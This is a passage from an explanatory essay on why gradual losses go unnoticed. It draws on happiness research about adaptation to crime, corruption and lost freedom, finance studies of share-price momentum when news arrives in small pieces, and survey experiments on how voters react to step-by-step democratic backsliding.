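The method is useful here because a scale could also shrink. If people in a declining country stopped imagining very good lives, each point might stand for 5 units of happiness instead of 10. Their happiness could halve, from 70 units to 35, and they would still answer 7. But losing a job would lower their answer by 1.2 points instead of 0.6. Researchers could check whether the effects of events like job loss have grown in countries where freedom has declined but reported satisfaction has not.

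Even if the scale doesn't change, a satisfaction score could stay flat because people's standards shift or because their feelings fade. Replication Index illustrates the first with a phone bought in 2026 that seems outdated in 2028, and the second with a new house that stops being exciting.

### Getting used to crime, corruption and limited freedom

Few panel studies follow people as their public institutions decline, so most of the evidence on public conditions comes from comparing places. Carol Graham, an economist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, grew up in Peru. In Lima she takes off her jewellery before going out and keeps her briefcase on the floor of the car so that nobody smashes the window. She would be outraged if she had to do the same outside her office.

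Graham (2009) argues in *Why Societies Stay Stuck in Bad Equilibrium* that such adaptation protects individuals but helps bad conditions persist. People who mind corruption less are less likely to fight it. She suggests this helps explain why Mobutu in Zaire and Fujimori in Peru stayed in power longer than most observers expected.

Graham's evidence includes a survey in Afghanistan, where victims of crime or corruption were not significantly less happy than others. Corruption was rarer in a few southern districts with more Taliban influence, and its victims there were less happy than average. In an African study she did with Matthew Hoover, being a victim of crime affected people's ratings of their living conditions less if they already felt unsafe. She also cites research by John Helliwell and colleagues on about 120 countries, in which corruption lowered life satisfaction least in Asia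 and Africa and most in Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand.

Freedom shows a similar pattern. Helliwell found that people who live in freedom are happier, and that freedom seems to matter more to those who expect it. Ronald Inglehart and colleagues also found a stronger link between freedom and happiness in freer countries. If people value freedom less once they have lived without it, a society that loses it slowly might gradually stop missing it.

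Graham's largest test used surveys of Latin Americans from 1998 to 2008. She and Soumya Chattopadhyay estimated each person's risk of being a victim of crime from their age, income, city, country's crime rate and other facts. They then used the part of victimisation that this estimate did not account for to measure how normal crime was for that person. People who scored higher on this measure were happier, after controlling for whether they had been victims, and the results for corruption were almost identical.

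This measure is hard to interpret because, among people who have been robbed, it is higher for those whose estimated risk was lower. If one victim had an estimated risk of 10% and another had a risk of 40%, the unexplained part is 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The result could therefore just mean that people in safer circumstances are happier. Graham notes that the measure may reflect other traits that affect happiness.

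### Why comparisons between countries are not enough

Even a simple comparison of robbery victims and non-victims can suggest that people have adapted to crime when they have not. Suppose that non-victims in a safe country rate their lives at 7.0 and victims at 6.4, while in a dangerous country non-victims rate theirs at 6.2 and victims at 6.0. Victims in the dangerous country are the least satisfied of the four groups, yet the gap between victims and non-victims is only 0.2 points there, compared with 0.6 in the safe country. The smaller gap could reflect adaptation, but it could also arise because fear of crime has lowered the ratings of everyone in the dangerous country, including people who haven't been robbed.

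Countries also differ in religion, family life, temperament and the way people use rating scales. "Crime" may mean a stolen phone in one country and an armed robbery in another. Graham points out that victims may feel less ashamed where many others have been victims too. That could make them happier even if they mind the crime just as much. Researchers cannot separate these possibilities by surveying each country only once, however many countries they include.

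Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer studied Swiss cantons, which give their citizens different rights to vote on laws. People were happier in cantons with stronger rights, and the difference was larger for Swiss citizens than for foreigners, who cannot vote in referendums. Both groups within a canton use the same roads and schools, so the extra benefit may come from taking part in votes. But Swiss citizens may differ from foreigners in other ways that vary between cantons.

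Comparing a country with itself over time is better still. In 2014 Helliwell and colleagues related changes in government quality to changes in life satisfaction in 157 countries between 2005 and 2012. They compared the ten countries whose public services had improved most with the ten whose services had worsened most, and estimated a difference in life satisfaction equal to the effect of a 40% rise in incomes. People had not fully adapted to these changes within seven years, which counts against the idea that they soon get used to any government.

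In the same study, how well governments delivered services generally mattered more to life satisfaction than how democratic they were, and democracy had a positive effect mainly in countries whose services were already good. Life satisfaction might therefore not fall if a government weakens the courts but keeps the hospitals running.

Life satisfaction is also too broad a measure to register most losses of this kind. Suppose people's opinion of the courts makes up 2% of their life satisfaction. If that opinion falls by 5 points out of 10, life satisfaction falls by 0.1 points. With 1,000 respondents in each of two surveys and a standard deviation of 2 points, chance alone often produces a difference of that size. The surveys could therefore fail to detect the decline even if every respondent had noticed and resented it.

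### Contentment and adaptive preferences

Afghans' survey answers show that contented people may know what they lack. Their average happiness was above the world average, but they scored well below the world average when asked how their lives compared with the best possible life. According to World Economics, their preferences for political freedom were also resilient.

Philosophers have a more basic objection to using satisfaction as a measure of harm. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, which a person forms unintentionally because an option is out of reach. The fox's new preference is no evidence that he is just as well off without the grapes. Elster contrasts adaptive preferences with deliberately learning to want what one can have, as a retired athlete might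 when she takes up coaching.

The economist Amartya Sen made a related argument that poor people with little hope of improvement may train themselves to want little and enjoy small mercies, so a measure based on their happiness would understate their deprivation. He cited a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen thought the widows had learned not to regard their own health as something to complain about, rather than that they were healthier.

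The survey does not show whether the widows had stopped noticing their poor health or still felt it but thought it improper to say so. The difference does not matter to Sen's argument, since they were ill in either case, but it could affect how readily they would have accepted a doctor's help.

An outsider can misuse Sen's argument to dismiss any contented person's opinion. Someone who is happy to let others make her decisions may simply have different priorities. Elster offers a partial test. If a person moves to the city, comes to prefer it, and still prefers it after returning to the village, she has learned something about the two places. If her preference reverses whenever her options change, it is more likely to be adaptive. One could apply the test to employees by restoring a freedom they say they do not miss. If they then use it and object to losing it again, their earlier contentment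 was weak evidence that the loss did not matter.

A need may also outlast the wish for it, as the four-country study of autonomy by Chen and colleagues suggests.

People who have adapted to a bad situation do not necessarily accept it forever. Graham gives the example of Medellín, Colombia, which once had one of the highest murder rates in the world. The rate then fell sharply, partly because of a determined mayor and partly because violence had reached a level that people would not tolerate. By 2008, 80% of residents had confidence in their police, compared with 50% in other Colombian cities. The earlier passivity may not have been adaptation at all. People can go along with corruption they hate because refusing to pay a bribe is slow and sometimes dangerous when everyone else pays.

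### Explaining an event away

The panel studies show that some feelings fade and others last, but not why. Wilson and Gilbert propose that emotions fade when people come to understand what caused them. They call their theory the AREA model, for attend, react, explain and adapt.

In the model, a person pays attention to an event and reacts emotionally if she judges that it is important to her and that she does not understand it. She then tries to explain it, which for Wilson and Gilbert means working out its nature, causes and consequences. If she succeeds, she thinks about it less often and feels less emotion when she does. Someone who sees a beggar outside her office for the first time may wonder what happened to him and whether to help. By the twentieth time, she has answered these questions and walks past.

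Under the model, people can stop noticing a problem without changing their standards. The office worker may still believe that nobody should have to beg, and she need not compare today's beggar with yesterday's, but the poverty outside her door no longer holds her attention.

Wilson and Gilbert tested the model's unusual prediction that understanding a pleasant event should shorten the pleasure. In one experiment, people watched an uplifting film about Rudy, a real college football player, and then read two equally happy accounts of his later life. Some learned which account was true, and others did not. Both groups were in a good mood at first. Five minutes later, those who did not know were in a better mood than those who did, and said they had thought more about the accounts.

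In another experiment, researchers gave people in a library a dollar coin attached to a card. The card came in two versions with the same vague information about the giver, but one arranged it under the questions "Who are we?" and "Why do we do this?" Five minutes later, people who got the version with questions were in a less positive mood than the others. The layout apparently made them feel that they understood the gift.

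Students also stayed in a good mood longest when they knew they would get one of two presents but not which one, longer even than students who knew they would get both. In a further study, people took a saliva test for a fictitious hormone that supposedly helps people work under pressure. Those who were told that their positive result was only 70% reliable were happier than those who were told that they definitely had the hormone. They also remembered less of an audiobook they heard afterwards, which suggests that they were still thinking about the test.

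These experiments concern small pleasures over a few minutes, and the evidence on losses is less direct. One study followed people who took a genetic test for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness that one of their parents had. A year later, both those who had learned that they probably carried the gene and those who had received good news were back at their earlier level of well-being. People with inconclusive results had lower well-being than either group. Wilson and Gilbert suspect that they thought about the disease more often. But inconclusive results did not occur at random. In the early 1990s the test relied on DNA from several relatives, so people with inconclusive results may have had smaller or more divided families to support them.

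Ethan Kross and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of explanation. They asked people to recall an encounter that had made them angry. Those who viewed it from a distance and wrote about why they had felt that way were less upset than those who relived it or wrote only about what they had felt. Explaining their feelings did not help people who relived the encounter.

### Losses that arrive with a reason

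If the model is right, people should pay little attention to a loss that comes with a ready explanation. In Wilson and Gilbert's example, two people may be equally surprised to lose their homes to a tornado, but the one who can explain the loss as God's will should be less upset, whether or not that explanation is true.

In 2012 Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced more than 200 of them to leave. The government said it wanted the same retirement age throughout the public service and more openings for younger lawyers. A citizen who had heard this could treat the departures as a pension matter and stop thinking about them. If the judges had left without any explanation, she would probably have kept asking why.

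People may accept a small loss even when the explanation for it is very poor. In 1978 Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask 120 people at a copying machine to let them go first. When the request was for a few pages, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, and 93% agreed if they heard the empty reason "because I have to make copies". A real reason worked no better. When the request was for 20 pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason. This was a study of politeness with about 20 people in each condition, but it suggests that an official who removes a freedom in small pieces may get away with reasons that nobody would accept for removing all of it.

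In the model, two other features of slow decline should reduce attention. Each step resembles the last, so people can explain this year's cut the same way they explained last year's. And a citizen who never goes to court may not regard the courts as important to her, in which case she will not look for an explanation.

But the model also predicts that people will keep worrying about some slow losses. Wilson and Gilbert expect people to have trouble settling on an explanation when several are plausible. The judges' retirement, which could also be explained by the government's wish to choose their successors, did not go unnoticed. The European Commission took Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled against the new age limit before the end of the year. Critics can therefore keep people aware of a loss by disputing the official reason for it. A person who depends on the courts and cannot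 tell whether they are still fair may, like someone with an inconclusive test result, worry for longer than if she knew they were unfair.

The model accounts less well for harms that continue. The residents near the new highway knew exactly why it was noisy, yet they stayed annoyed. Wilson and Gilbert reply that traffic noise is varied and unpredictable, so each lorry is a new event, whereas people do get used to predictable noise. Unemployed people may also understand perfectly well that their factory closed and still be dissatisfied until they find work. The model uses "explain" so broadly that one can nearly always say afterwards that people who did not adapt had not fully understood what happened. Wilson and Gilbert admit that they cannot measure the process directly and that their definition may be too broad.

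A direct experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could tell employees at several firms about the same reduction in their say over working hours, giving some no reason, some an empty reason and some a good one. A month later, they could ask how often the employees had thought about it. They could also vary whether the reduction came all at once or in six small steps. If an empty reason made people think about the loss less often only when the steps were small, explanation would help account for why slow losses meet less resistance. The researchers would also have to ask whether employees still remembered the change and disapproved of it, because someone who has stopped thinking about a loss may be just as opposed to it when a colleague brings it up.

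## Share prices and news that arrives in small pieces

Finance researchers have tested whether investors react less to news that arrives in small pieces than to the same amount of news in a few large ones. They can study records of trades, whereas researchers have to ask an employee whether she has stopped thinking about a loss. Later prices can show whether investors reacted too little to the information available to them.

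### Momentum as a sign of slow reaction

Shares that have done better or worse than others over the past three to twelve months tend to keep doing so for some months, a pattern economists call momentum. It has puzzled them since Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman described it in 1993, because past prices are public and should not help anyone predict future ones.

Momentum may arise because investors react slowly to news. If good news makes a $100 share worth $120, but investors at first take in only three-quarters of it, the price rises to $115 and the last $5 comes later. Momentum could also come from overreaction, if investors chase a rising price until it is too high. The price should then eventually fall back, so researchers track prices for several years to tell the two explanations apart.

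### Two shares that both rose 20%

Da, Gurun and Warachka (2014), in *Frog in the Pan*, proposed that many investors overlook pieces of news below a certain size and catch up with them later. They could not observe every piece of news, so they used daily price changes as a substitute. Their measure of how jumpy the news was, information discreteness or ID, is

ID = sign of the past return × (share of days with a loss − share of days with a gain)

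The sign is +1 if the share rose over the past year and −1 if it fell. A low ID means the news was continuous, and a high ID means it was discrete.

Two hypothetical shares each rose 20% over 250 trading days, ignoring compounding. The first gained 0.5% on 145 days and lost 0.5% on 105. It lost on 42% of days and gained on 58%, so its ID is 0.42 − 0.58, or −0.16. The second rose 6.5% on four days and moved 0.25% on each of the others, up on 111 and down on 135. Its ID is 0.54 − 0.46, or 0.08. For a share that fell, the sign reverses, so a year of many small losses also gives a low ID.

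The measure ignores the size of each change. Six gains of 2 points have the same ID as five gains of 1 point and one of 7, although the second series is jumpier. When Da and colleagues gave small changes more weight, their results became somewhat stronger. The differences between real shares were modest. The average ID was −0.10 in the most continuous fifth of shares and 0.03 in the most discrete fifth. Changing about 16 days in 250 from losses to gains would make the same difference.

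### Slow winners and slow losers

Da and colleagues sorted American shares from 1927 to 2007 into fifths by past return, then sorted each fifth by ID. They calculated how the best and worst past performers did over the next six months.

| How the past return built up | Past winners | Past losers | Momentum (winners minus losers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly small changes | 9.56% | 3.62% | 5.94% |
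| A few jumps | 7.53% | 9.60% | −2.07% |

Momentum after continuous news lasted eight months, compared with two after discrete news. It did not reverse over three years, which suggests that investors had reacted too slowly rather than too much.

About three-quarters of the gap between the two rows comes from the losers. Shares that had fallen gradually went on to do 6 points worse than shares that had fallen in jumps, while gradual winners did only 2 points better than winners that had risen in jumps. Investors seem to have been slower to notice gradual decline than gradual improvement, whereas O'Brien and Klein's participants needed less evidence to recognise decline. But the difference between losers and winners may come from how people trade, since anyone can buy a share that looks too cheap, but an investor has to borrow a share she doesn't own before she can bet against it. The difference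 was smaller after 1980, when losers accounted for a little over half of the gap.

The hypothesis can explain the negative figure for discrete news. A share that rose in a few jumps often fell on most other days. If investors overlooked the small pieces of bad news on those days, its price was too high and should later have fallen. But the figure was not negative from 1980 onwards. Momentum in that period was 2.36% after discrete news, which could be due to chance, and 9.10% after continuous news.

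If inattention causes the delay, it should be worse for shares that fewer people watch closely. The next table shows, for several kinds of company, how many percentage points stronger momentum was after continuous news than after discrete news. The data begin between 1980 and 1992.

| Kind of company | Likely to get less attention | Likely to get more attention |
|---|---|---|
| Few or many news articles | 5.89 | 3.75 |
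| Few or many analysts | 6.83 | 3.41 |
| Small or large | 7.17 | 4.92 |
| Dispersed or concentrated institutional owners | 11.23 | 5.44 |

All four comparisons point the same way. The evidence on news articles is the weakest, because the difference is statistically significant only after adjusting for standard measures of risk. Journalists also write more about companies whose news comes in jumps, so it is hard to tell how much the coverage itself helps. Professional analysts also showed the delay, as their profit forecasts were further off after continuous news.

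Another possible cause is that individual investors judge a share by what they paid for it, so they sell winners too early and hold on to losers. But Da and colleagues found that after continuous news, investors bought more of the winners than they sold and sold more of the losers than they bought, as one would expect if they were catching up with old news.

### Linked companies and other countries

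News about one company often matters to another. Pareto Asset Management's *The frog-boiling society* (2022) describes a maker of golf club heads that sold half its output to one golf company. When that customer announced very bad news, the supplier's share price took two months to fall.

Huang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A frog in every pan*, found that such delays depend on how the news arrives. When a company's share price moved in jumps, investors adjusted the prices of linked companies sooner than when it moved by the same total amount in small steps. This held for many kinds of link, including shared analysts. If the same is true of institutions, the effects of a slow decline in the courts on, for example, banks' willingness to lend could be even harder to notice than the decline itself.

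The original result also holds outside the United States. *What Explains Momentum?* (Goyal, Jegadeesh and Subrahmanyam, 2022) compared several explanations for momentum in 49 other countries from 1993 to 2020. ID was the only measure that consistently predicted the strength of momentum, in rich and emerging markets and in both halves of the period. But taking ID into account reduced the average strength of momentum by only about a quarter, so most of it needs another explanation. The published version, *Empirical determinants of momentum* (2025), also found some support for the idea that overconfident investors cause momentum.

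Outside the United States, momentum was stronger in companies that more analysts followed than expected for their size. This counts against a simple explanation based on attention, because momentum should have been weaker in those companies if analysts help news to spread.

### Rival explanations

Share prices may sometimes respond late to news because traders who see that a price is wrong cannot correct it quickly, rather than because nobody has noticed. *Decoding Momentum Spillover Effects* (Wang, 2025) separates price changes during trading hours from those overnight, using linked American companies from 1992 to 2021. Amateurs tend to trade when the market opens, and professionals during the day. After linked companies had risen overnight, a company's shares gained 1.40% a month overnight relative to others and lost 1.43% during the day. In Wang's explanation, amateurs chase eye-catching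 news and push opening prices too high, and professionals then push them back. After linked companies had risen during the day, a company's shares gained 0.72% a month overall, apparently because professionals were still catching up. Wang attributes their delay partly to the costs and limits of trading.

*Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (2026) points out that news can also spread slowly among investors who each react as soon as they hear it. The paper also describes herding, in which investors copy one another and prolong a trend until the copying weakens and the price reverses. Herding fits poorly with the lack of reversal after continuous news. The slow spread of news fits better, but is hard to distinguish from inattention using prices alone.

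*When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) examines live betting on basketball games. Prices generally adjusted more fully after conspicuous events, such as three-point shots and changes of lead, but in markets with little trading the same events were associated with larger pricing errors. Noticing that a price is wrong is not enough to correct it, because the person who notices must also find people to trade with.

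Such studies can overstate how slowly people react. The basketball study compared prices with an estimate of what they should have been, and *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) explains what happens when an estimate of this kind contains random errors:

apparent reaction = true reaction × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If the errors have a third of the variance of the true values, a market that reacts fully will seem to react only 75% as much as it should. Da and colleagues' test is less prone to this problem because it uses later prices instead of an estimate.

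The most direct challenge comes from *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021), which found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If each small piece of bad news about the courts is weak evidence of decline, citizens should then become alarmed too soon. The two findings may be compatible if one concerns noticing news and the other concerns interpreting it. Participants in an experiment are shown each signal and only have to interpret it, whereas an investor with thousands of shares to choose from may never see a given piece of news. This difference could not explain overreaction by people who follow a market closely, but they are also the least likely to miss small news.

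Results like these also call for caution because a pattern that seems to describe investors in general may depend heavily on a small group of unusual shares. *The Intersection of Expected Returns* (Sobotka, 2025) examined 164 patterns that researchers had found in share returns. Leaving out the tenth of shares that appeared in the most patterns each month cut the average pattern's return by about 40%.

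### Why the error does not last

Share prices avoid several problems that weaken the evidence from laboratories and surveys. Investors lose real money when they are wrong. Their judgements are all in the same unit, so a researcher can match a gradual 20% change with a sudden one, which nobody can do for a loss of autonomy. Later prices show how large the first error was, so researchers don't have to ask investors what they noticed or how they use a rating scale.

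But the delays lasted months, whereas Hungary's courts declined over 16 years. Investors who spot a wrong price can profit from it, and their trades help to correct it. *Alpha Decay* (2016) followed shares after professional fund managers first bought them. The shares beat a standard benchmark by 0.37% in the first month, but by almost nothing in the twelfth. The managers' further purchases also dwindled over the year. The price gains did not reverse, so the managers seem to have been right about many of these shares before other investors were.

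Investors seeking profit shorten each delay, but they don't prevent new ones. Da and colleagues found no decline between 1992 and 2007 in the returns from betting on momentum after continuous news, although anyone could have calculated ID from public prices. Even so, if some attentive investors have enough money, their trading will soon make the price more accurate, and inattentive investors will see that price without having followed the news.

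### Who profits from noticing institutional decline

Courts have no share price, and the nearest equivalent may be the price of a government's bonds. An investor who expects weaker courts to make a country poorer can sell its bonds before others do, and the falling price may warn people who had not been paying attention. But bondholders care mainly about repayment, so they have little reason to sell if the government repays them and interferes only in court cases against its critics. Selling also corrects only the price of the bonds and does not repair the courts.

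A shareholder who notices a decline early can sell. A citizen who notices a decline in her country's courts can escape it only by emigrating, and if she stays, she gains little from noticing first unless many others join her. The result on ownership is the closest the finance research comes to her position, because responsibility for watching the courts is spread across all citizens. The delay was about twice as large in companies whose institutional owners were dispersed, perhaps because no single owner had enough at stake to watch closely, though such companies may also differ in other ways.

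A company with a large lawsuit pending does have a lot at stake, and it may notice before anyone else that judges have become less independent. But it can protect itself by requiring foreign arbitration in its next contracts, without telling anyone why. An investor who trades on what she has noticed, by contrast, moves the price, which gives other people a hint of what she knows.

People could profit from noticing slow change if they were able to bet on whether a country's score on a courts index will fall below 50 within five years. The odds would then serve as a public warning. The basketball study suggests that such a market would need many traders to work well, and it could be no better than the index.

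Opposition politicians and journalists already gain votes or readers by pointing out decline. But this reward depends on whether people believe them, which may have little to do with whether they are right. A politician who warns of a decline that never comes may win the election before anyone can tell that the warning was wrong, whereas a trader who bets on such a decline loses money.

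## Voters and the gradual weakening of democracy

A politician who warns that the courts are weakening has to persuade people who already like the government. Political scientists have run experiments to test when supporters turn against a leader for weakening democracy, and whether the order of the steps that weaken it matters.

### Weakening democracy by legal steps

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defines democratic backsliding as the state weakening or eliminating any of the institutions that sustain a democracy. This includes military coups, which have become rarer since the Cold War. A slower form, which Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, has become more common. In it, an elected leader uses legal means to weaken the checks on executive power one by one.

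Turkey is one of Bermeo's examples. In 2010 a referendum approved about two dozen constitutional changes, including one that let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 a new law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges. Within six months, more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts.

Bermeo gives several reasons why such changes meet little resistance. New rules for electoral commissions or district boundaries seem too technical to protest about. When judges or journalists object, the government can dismiss them as special interests. No single event prompts people to protest. Established democracies also change such laws routinely, so one change is weak evidence of bad intentions. Finally, leaders tend to make these changes where a majority already supports them, a reason that has nothing to do with perception.

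Later writers mostly reserve the word "backsliding" for the gradual erosion of democracy under elected governments. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, counted 25 countries that had gone through it since 1990. By early April 2026, only four of them had reversed the decline.

### Gaining support by doing less than people feared

Grillo and Prato (2021), in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, propose that a leader can become more popular by threatening democracy and then partly backing down. Their model uses Kőszegi and Rabin's idea that people compare outcomes with what they expected. A citizen supports the leader if this sum is at least zero:

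u + η(u − reference point)

Here u is how good or bad the leader's conduct is for the voter, the reference point is the u she expected, and η is the weight she gives to the surprise. She forms her expectation after the leader makes the threat but before she knows how far the leader will go.

Suppose a leader threatens a law that would cost the courts 10 points on a 100-point index. Suppose also that five in seven leaders who make such threats carry them out in full, and the other two settle for a version that costs 3 points. A citizen who cares only about the courts expects to lose 8 points. If the leader settles for 3 and η is 1, the leader scores −3 + (−3 + 8), or +2. A leader who carried out the threat would score −12, and one who had never threatened the courts would score 0. The citizen therefore thinks best of the leader who took 3 points, because she is relieved not to have lost more.

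She feels this relief only because she dislikes backsliding. Someone who wanted weaker courts would be disappointed by the retreat.

The relief also depends on other leaders meaning what they say. If they all settled for 3 points, citizens would expect to lose 3, and the sum would be −3. Grillo and Prato therefore expect this tactic mainly where voters are unsure what a leader really wants, for example because parties no longer stand for clear programmes. The same leader should also find it hard to repeat the tactic, since voters who have seen one retreat will be less afraid the next time.

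Polls from several countries show the pattern the model predicts. The first two rows of the table give the leader's net approval (the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove), and the third gives the party's share of support.

| Threat and retreat | Before | After the threat | After the retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boris Johnson suspends the British Parliament, then accepts a court ruling against it (2019) | −7 | −18 | +2 |
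| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party contests its defeat in Istanbul's mayoral election, then accepts losing the rerun (2019) | −2.2 | −6.6 | +1.3 |
| Poland's Law and Justice party lets an abortion ban advance, then drops it after mass protests (2016) | About 40 | 35 | 38 |

Grillo and Prato offer these cases as illustrations, and other events could explain them. Johnson also reached a Brexit deal with the European Union in October 2019, which may have pleased more voters than his respect for the court did. Law and Justice recovered most of its losses but ended slightly below where it had started.

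### Starting with mild steps

Under the theory of stealth, a leader does better with the opposite order, because mild first steps give voters little reason to suspect worse ones. In a model by Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski, the leader takes so many small steps that voters realise the leader is an autocrat only when removal is no longer possible. These voters may be waiting for better evidence, as the ideal observer of a noisy court index has to, without having got used to anything.

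The two theories differ on which order is safer for the leader. Yeung (2025) tested this in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* with 4,234 American adults. Each person read about a governor of their state who shared their party and their views on education funding, taxes, immigration and marijuana. For people without a party, Yeung chose the governor's party at random. The governor took six actions, supposedly three months apart. After each one, people said whether they would vote to recall the governor, or remove them before the term ended.

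Yeung had asked 1,568 other people how harmful each action was to democracy. From mildest to worst, the governor

- barred election officials from taking money from non-partisan organisations that help run elections
- supervised police investigations of politicians
- banned rallies by the other party's extremists in the state capital
- ruled by executive order when the other party's legislators blocked a law
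- signed a map of voting districts that gave the governor's party extra seats
- proposed abolishing the bipartisan election commission.

Some people read these actions from mildest to worst, some from worst to mildest, and some in an irregular order. A fourth group read about six controversial actions that broke no democratic principle, such as vetoing a bill or delaying a budget. The third column of the table shows how much more likely people in the first three groups were than those in the fourth to turn against the governor at any given step, if they had not already done so.

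| Governor's actions | People | Increase in the chance of turning against the governor at each step | Never voted for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, mildest first | 1,061 | 37% | 18–19% |
| Violations, worst first | 1,046 | 81% | 18–19% |
| Violations, irregular order | 1,067 | 43% | 18–19% |
| No violations | 1,060 | – | 40% |

People who read the worst action first were 32% more likely to turn against the governor at any given step than those who read the mildest first. The mildest-first and irregular orders did not differ reliably, although Yeung had predicted that starting mildly would protect the governor best.

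The 32% is an average, and nearly all of the difference arose early. After one action, 52% of the worst-first group had voted for recall, compared with 30% of the mildest-first group. After two, the figures were about 68% and 46%. By the sixth, the two groups were level, so the mildest-first order delayed votes for recall but did not prevent them.

Voters could produce this delay even if they notice everything and never change their standards. Suppose each person has a fixed limit and votes for recall as soon as one action exceeds it. If the worst action comes first, everyone whose limit it exceeds reacts at once, but if it comes last, some of them have no reason to react until the end. The same number of people eventually react either way. If people had grown used to the violations as the violations gradually got worse, more of the mildest-first group should have stayed loyal to the end,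 but that did not happen.

But people read all six actions within minutes, in neutral language and with no other news in between. They had no time to forget the first action and no excuses from the governor to consider. The actions' average harm ratings ranged only from 50 to 68 out of 100, so nobody saw a progression from trivial acts to outrageous ones. Yeung also did not compare six small violations with a single large one, which would have tested more directly whether slowness protects a leader.

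The experiment is weaker evidence against Grillo and Prato. Each of the governor's actions was a new violation, whereas the leader in their model makes a threat and then retreats from it. Yeung's main measure also counted only a person's first vote for recall. When the worst action came first, someone who voted for recall and then felt relieved by the milder actions would still count as having turned against the governor at the first step.

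Respondents lose nothing by voting for recall in a survey, and they may do it with little provocation. About 60% voted at some point to recall the governor who had broken no democratic principle, and the violations raised that share by only 21 points.

A delay could still matter a great deal outside a survey. If the only recall election had come after the second action, and no voters had changed their minds, the governor who started mildly would have survived with 46% against, while the one who started with the worst action would have lost with 68% against. Voters in the experiment got another chance three months later, but a real governor could use that time to take control of the election commission.

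### Recognising a first step

Mild steps are most useful to a leader if they make later, more serious ones possible. In *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, Clayton (2022) tested whether people see the danger in such early steps. In August 2022, 2,914 American Democrats and Republicans each read about a party's actions in another state's legislature. One group read that the party had passed a law allowing the legislature to review vote counts and reject election results. Another group also read that the party then lost an election, claimed fraud with very little evidence, and used the law to reject the result. A control group read about a measure that did not threaten democracy.

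| What people read about | Saw a threat to democracy | Supported the party's action |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless measure | 43.8% | 58.4% |
| The law allowing rejection of results | 64.8% | 44.5% |
| The law and its later use | 75.1% | About a third |

Most people saw the danger before anyone had used the law, which counts against the idea that early steps go unnoticed. Seeing the consequences alarmed only another 10%. However, almost 44% also saw a threat in the harmless measure, so some who objected to the law may object to almost anything. Clayton's experiment also drew people's attention to the law, which voters might otherwise never hear about.

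Voters may also be better at recognising some losses than others. *How Ordinary Citizens Detect and Evaluate Democratic Regression* describes a survey experiment in Britain, the United States, Germany, Denmark and Spain, in which people read invented newspaper articles about small attacks on elections, civil liberties or the courts in their own country. Participants could detect backsliding, but mostly when it concerned elections, and they were less likely to detect it when politicians justified it in terms that matched the participants' own views. These results came before the main analysis, so they are only a hint that courts are harder to judge than elections.

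Real elections provide some evidence that visibility matters. *Visibility of autocratization and election outcomes* (Hern, 2025) studied 98 competitive elections in 25 African countries between 1991 and 2023. Voters tended to remove leaders who were eroding democracy, but only when the erosion was visible. Hern counts an act as visible if it is public, violent or blatantly undemocratic, such as arresting an opponent on a flimsy charge, whereas packing a court is harder to see.

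A leader who already expects to lose may be more willing to arrest opponents, in which case the arrests would be a sign of weakness rather than the cause of the defeat. Hern examined nine recent elections to check for this, and used surveys from four countries where democracy was weakening. People who perceived the erosion were more likely to prefer the opposition, even after Hern accounted for their party and the state of the economy. But people who dislike a government for other reasons may also be quicker to call it undemocratic.

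### Noticing a violation and staying with the party

A voter who supports a leader while the courts weaken may simply prefer that leader's party. In one study, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik concluded that only a small fraction of Americans put democratic principles first when they vote. If so, telling people about the decline would not change many votes.

In Clayton's experiment, people answered separate questions about whether an action was a threat and whether they supported it, which helps distinguish the two explanations. Democrats were about equally likely to see a threat whichever party was responsible, but their support for the law, or for its use to reject an election, was 25 to 28 points higher when their own party was responsible. They seem to have noticed the problem and discounted it. Among Republicans, the gap in support was 44 to 45 points, and they also saw less of a threat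 when their own party was responsible.

Democrats did judge threats by which party was behind them in Clayton's second experiment, so the difference between the parties is probably not stable. Democrats and Republicans also both preferred their own party's harmless measures, so part of each gap is ordinary loyalty rather than a special tolerance for undemocratic acts.

The Republican answers in the first experiment fit Suthan Krishnarajan's explanation that voters persuade themselves that what their party did was democratic. Such a voter knows what happened but doesn't count it as a violation, and she would deny that she is giving up democracy for her party. She would answer correctly if asked whether the government dismissed a judge, so to detect this, one would have to ask whether the same dismissal would be acceptable if the other party had done it.

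People also disagree about what democracy requires. In an experiment in Germany and Poland, *Democracy I Like* found that people were willing to defend the institutions they considered important, whether or not these matched theorists' definitions of democracy. A voter who thinks democracy means carrying out the majority's wishes may not see it as a loss when a government weakens the courts.

Gradual change can help a leader even if voters see it clearly and regret it. Suppose a voter thinks her party's policies are worth 5 points to her each term, while its attacks on the courts lose her 3 points each term that no later government will restore. If she thinks only about the coming term, she will vote for the party every time. After four terms, she has lost 12 points from the damage to the courts. She would have refused to lose 12 points at once for 5 points of policy, but she never faced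 that choice. She needs to think further ahead, and reminding her how good the courts used to be would not help her do that.

Researchers could follow the same voters as a democracy weakens to test whether they fail to notice the changes or notice them but support their party anyway. Each year, the researchers would ask the voters what the government had done, whether that was acceptable in a democracy, and how they would vote. They would then give half of the voters an accurate history of the changes. Voters who had not noticed the changes should revise their answers about the facts and perhaps their votes. Those who had noticed but preferred their party anyway should learn little and vote as before.

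### Teaching people how democracies decline

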